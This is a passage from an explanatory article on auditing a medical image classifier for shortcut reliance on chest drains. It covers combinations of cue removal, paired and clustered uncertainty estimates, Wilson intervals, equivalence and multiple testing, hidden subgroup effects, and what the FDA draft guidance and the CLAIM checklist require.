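The 50 discarded patients weaken the result for the drain. Removing the drain changed 4 of 200 answers, or 2%. If it had also changed the answers for all 50 discarded patients, the rate would have been 54 of 250, or 21.6%, well above the 5% that the auditor predicted.

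### Cues that replace each other and cues that work together

The opposite case is a classifier that answers "yes" only when it detects both the air and the drain. A third possibility is that the classifier adds up the evidence from each. The table compares the audited classifier with two more invented ones:

| | Either cue is enough | Both cues needed | Evidence adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
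| Air erased | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Drain removed | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Both removed | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Sum of the two separate falls | 0.05 | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| Fall after removing both | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

If removing both cues causes a much larger fall than the sum of the separate falls, the cues can replace each other. If it causes a much smaller fall, the classifier needs both cues, and adding the separate falls counts the same loss twice.

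The classifier that needs both the air and the drain would pass a test that only erases the air and makes a matched edit elsewhere. Its score would fall sharply after the first edit and stay high after the second. But it would miss the condition in untreated patients, because they have no drain.

The third classifier shows why the scale matters. In log-odds, its score is 4 for the original image, 1 with either cue removed and −2 with both removed. Removing either cue lowers the score by 3 and removing both lowers it by 6, so the effects add up. In probabilities, removing both cues lowers the score by 0.86, which is more than the 0.50 total from removing each one separately. This looks like partial replacement, but it happens because a probability can't rise above 1. For a doctor who sees only a "yes" or "no", the cues do replace each other, since either one alone keeps the probability above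 0.5. An auditor should therefore report both scales.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a lesion and five markers have $2^6 = 64$ combinations. The auditor can start by treating all the markers as one group, which reduces the number to four, and separate them only if the group matters. To choose which markers to include, Liu and colleagues offer a ranking method from engineering. In their example, an audit of software that detects hip fractures, the auditors scored each possible failure for severity and for frequency, each from 1 to 4. Liu and colleagues warn that the resulting number only ranks the risks and doesn't measure safety.

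If the four premises hold, these are the main patterns and what they allow the auditor to conclude:

| Air erased | Drain removed | Both removed | Matched edit | Conclusion allowed | Conclusion excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stable | Falls | Stable | The classifier relies on the air | The drain alone is enough |
| Stable | Falls | Falls | Stable | It relies on the drain | The air alone is enough |
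| Stable | Stable | Falls | Stable | Either cue is enough | It ignores both |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Stable | It uses both | Either cue alone keeps the score as high |
| Stable | Stable | Stable | Stable | It uses something else or ignores the film | It needs the air or the drain |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls as much | It reacts to editing, so the third premise fails | None about the air or drain |

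An auditor whose only tests are erasing the air and making a matched edit can't tell the first row from the fourth, or the second, third and fifth rows from one another. For the fifth row, the auditor also needs a positive control to rule out a test that is too weak. Even if the results fit the first row, the classifier may still use some other marker that nobody removed.

### How certain the numbers are

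Each patient provides both the original film and the edited one, so the auditor should analyse the difference within each pair. If $d_i$ is the fall in score for patient $i$, the uncertainty of the average fall is its standard error,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ the number of patients. Suppose that scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.20 and that the original and edited scores have a correlation of 0.9. The differences then have a standard deviation of only 0.09. Comparing two separate groups of patients would require ten times as many people in each group for the same precision.

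The auditor can calculate the differences in probability or in log-odds. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.51 are both 0.04 in probability, but the first is 1.65 in log-odds and the second is 0.16. Log-odds are therefore better for detecting changes in the scores of a nearly certain classifier. But they exaggerate rounding errors near 0 and 1, and a score of exactly 1 has no finite log-odds.

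Several films of one patient aren't independent evidence. The FDA's draft warns that ignoring this can make intervals too narrow, and it names the bootstrap as one solution. To use it, the auditor draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample has as many patients as the original. The new sample includes all the films and edits of a patient each time that patient is drawn. The auditor calculates the average fall, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

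If each patient has $m$ films and the differences for one patient's films have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average difference is $1+(m-1)r$ times what it would be with independent films. If 50 patients have ten films each and $r$ is 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the 500 films give an average about as precise as 91 independent films would.

For yes-or-no answers, the auditor usually reports the share that changed. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent answers changed, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

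$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

For a change rate of 10%, this gives:

| Answers changed | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 17.0 points |
| 50 of 500 | 7.7% to 12.9% | 5.3 points |

With 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be 5% or 20%. Testing ten times as many cases would make the range of plausible rates only about three times narrower.

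#### No significant change and no important change

Testers often report that a negative control caused "no significant change", which may only mean that the test was too small to detect one. To show stability, they have to choose a margin in advance, such as a fall or rise of 0.05, and show that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within it. Statisticians call this an equivalence test.

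Suppose that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. In an audit of 20 patients, an average fall of 0.03 has a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.08. It includes zero, so the change isn't significant, but it also includes changes larger than the margin. In an audit of 500 patients, an average fall of 0.02 has an interval from 0.011 to 0.029. That change is significant, yet it is too small to matter by the auditor's own rule. The larger audit has shown stability, and the smaller one hasn't. (The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which is slightly less strict.)

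The margin needs a clinical reason. A change of 0.05 is harmless if nearly every patient scores close to 0 or 1, but not if many score close to the cut-off.

#### Many tests and hidden groups

If an auditor tests 20 markers that have no effect, each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by 20, to 0.25%, keeps that chance below 5%. The FDA's draft recommends deciding in advance how to handle multiple tests.

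To show that the classifier is stable under all 20 changes, the auditor needs it to pass every equivalence test, so each test can keep its normal threshold. But a stable classifier may still fail a test by chance. If each test has a 90% chance of confirming real stability and the tests are independent, a stable classifier passes all 20 only 12% of the time.

An average can also hide a large effect in a small group of patients. In the invented audit, removing the drain lowered the score by an average of 0.02. That would happen if the score fell by 0.40 for the 10 patients with the smallest pockets of air and didn't change for the other 190. The classifier would then depend on the drain for the patients whose disease is hardest to see. All four changed answers could come from these 10 patients, a rate of 40%.

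The hip-fracture audit found a real example of this. The software was wrong on 2.5% of all cases but on 50% of those with abnormal bones or joints. The auditors noticed the pattern while reviewing the errors, then labelled all such hips to measure it. Liu and colleagues advise treating subgroup results as leads to confirm in a larger sample, because small groups and repeated testing produce many false alarms. In the invented audit, the interval for 4 of 10 is 17% to 69%, so the hospital would need more patients with small pneumothoraces.

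The conclusion also applies only to the version tested. Müller and Berens found that how much a model relied on a shortcut depended on how strongly the shortcut and the label were linked in the training data. Retraining on a different mix of patients could therefore change an audit's result even if the network's design stays the same. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to describe any differences between the version they tested and the one they release.

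### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Neither the main reporting checklist for medical imaging studies nor the FDA's draft guidance requires erasing a lesion, removing a marker or making a matched edit. The audit framework by Liu and colleagues comes closest, recommending error review, subgroup testing and "adversarial testing". They compare adversarial testing in medicine to changing the input and observing how the model behaves. They list it as a task for developers and, "if possible", for hospitals and other users.

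Their definition of an error supports this kind of test because it includes right answers reached by a clearly flawed process, which they treat as a sign of a high risk of future mistakes. They also argue that an auditor who can submit new cases and receive the outputs gets most of the benefit of full access to the model, a more optimistic view than that of Casper and colleagues. The framework's remedies for problems found in an audit range from retraining the model to restricting or ending its use. The hospital in the invented example could stop using the classifier on patients who already have a drain. However, the framework is a proposal in a medical journal, and no hospital has to follow it.

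*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) lists 44 items that researchers should report. One is an analysis of how robust or sensitive the model is to "various assumptions or initial conditions". An input test could fit this item, but so could many other analyses. Another is a description of explanation methods, "if applied". Researchers may answer "no" to any item, and the checklist encourages them to explain why.

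Researchers often leave out even these general items. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined earlier reviews that had checked 421 studies against the checklist's 2020 version. At least half of the studies to which each of these items applied didn't report it: measures of statistical uncertainty, an analysis of the model's mistakes, and explanation methods and how the researchers had validated them. Some of the studies were older than the checklist.

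FDA's draft describes shortcuts that arise when diseased cases all come from one instrument or all include a ruler, and warns that such a shortcut is especially hard to find if the test images contain it too. It recommends checking, "as appropriate", whether a product can cope with foreseeable changes in its input, and mentions that image classifiers may be sensitive to shifts, rotation, lighting and noise. Those checks resemble some negative controls, but the draft's recommendations on performance testing don't include removing the evidence of disease to see whether the answer changes. The recommendations also wouldn't be binding, since "should" in FDA guidance means only that something is recommended.

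The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to evaluate devices built on generative AI, which could include vision-language models, before they go on sale. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. For now, a hospital that wants to know what a product relies on has to ask the manufacturer for these tests or run them itself.
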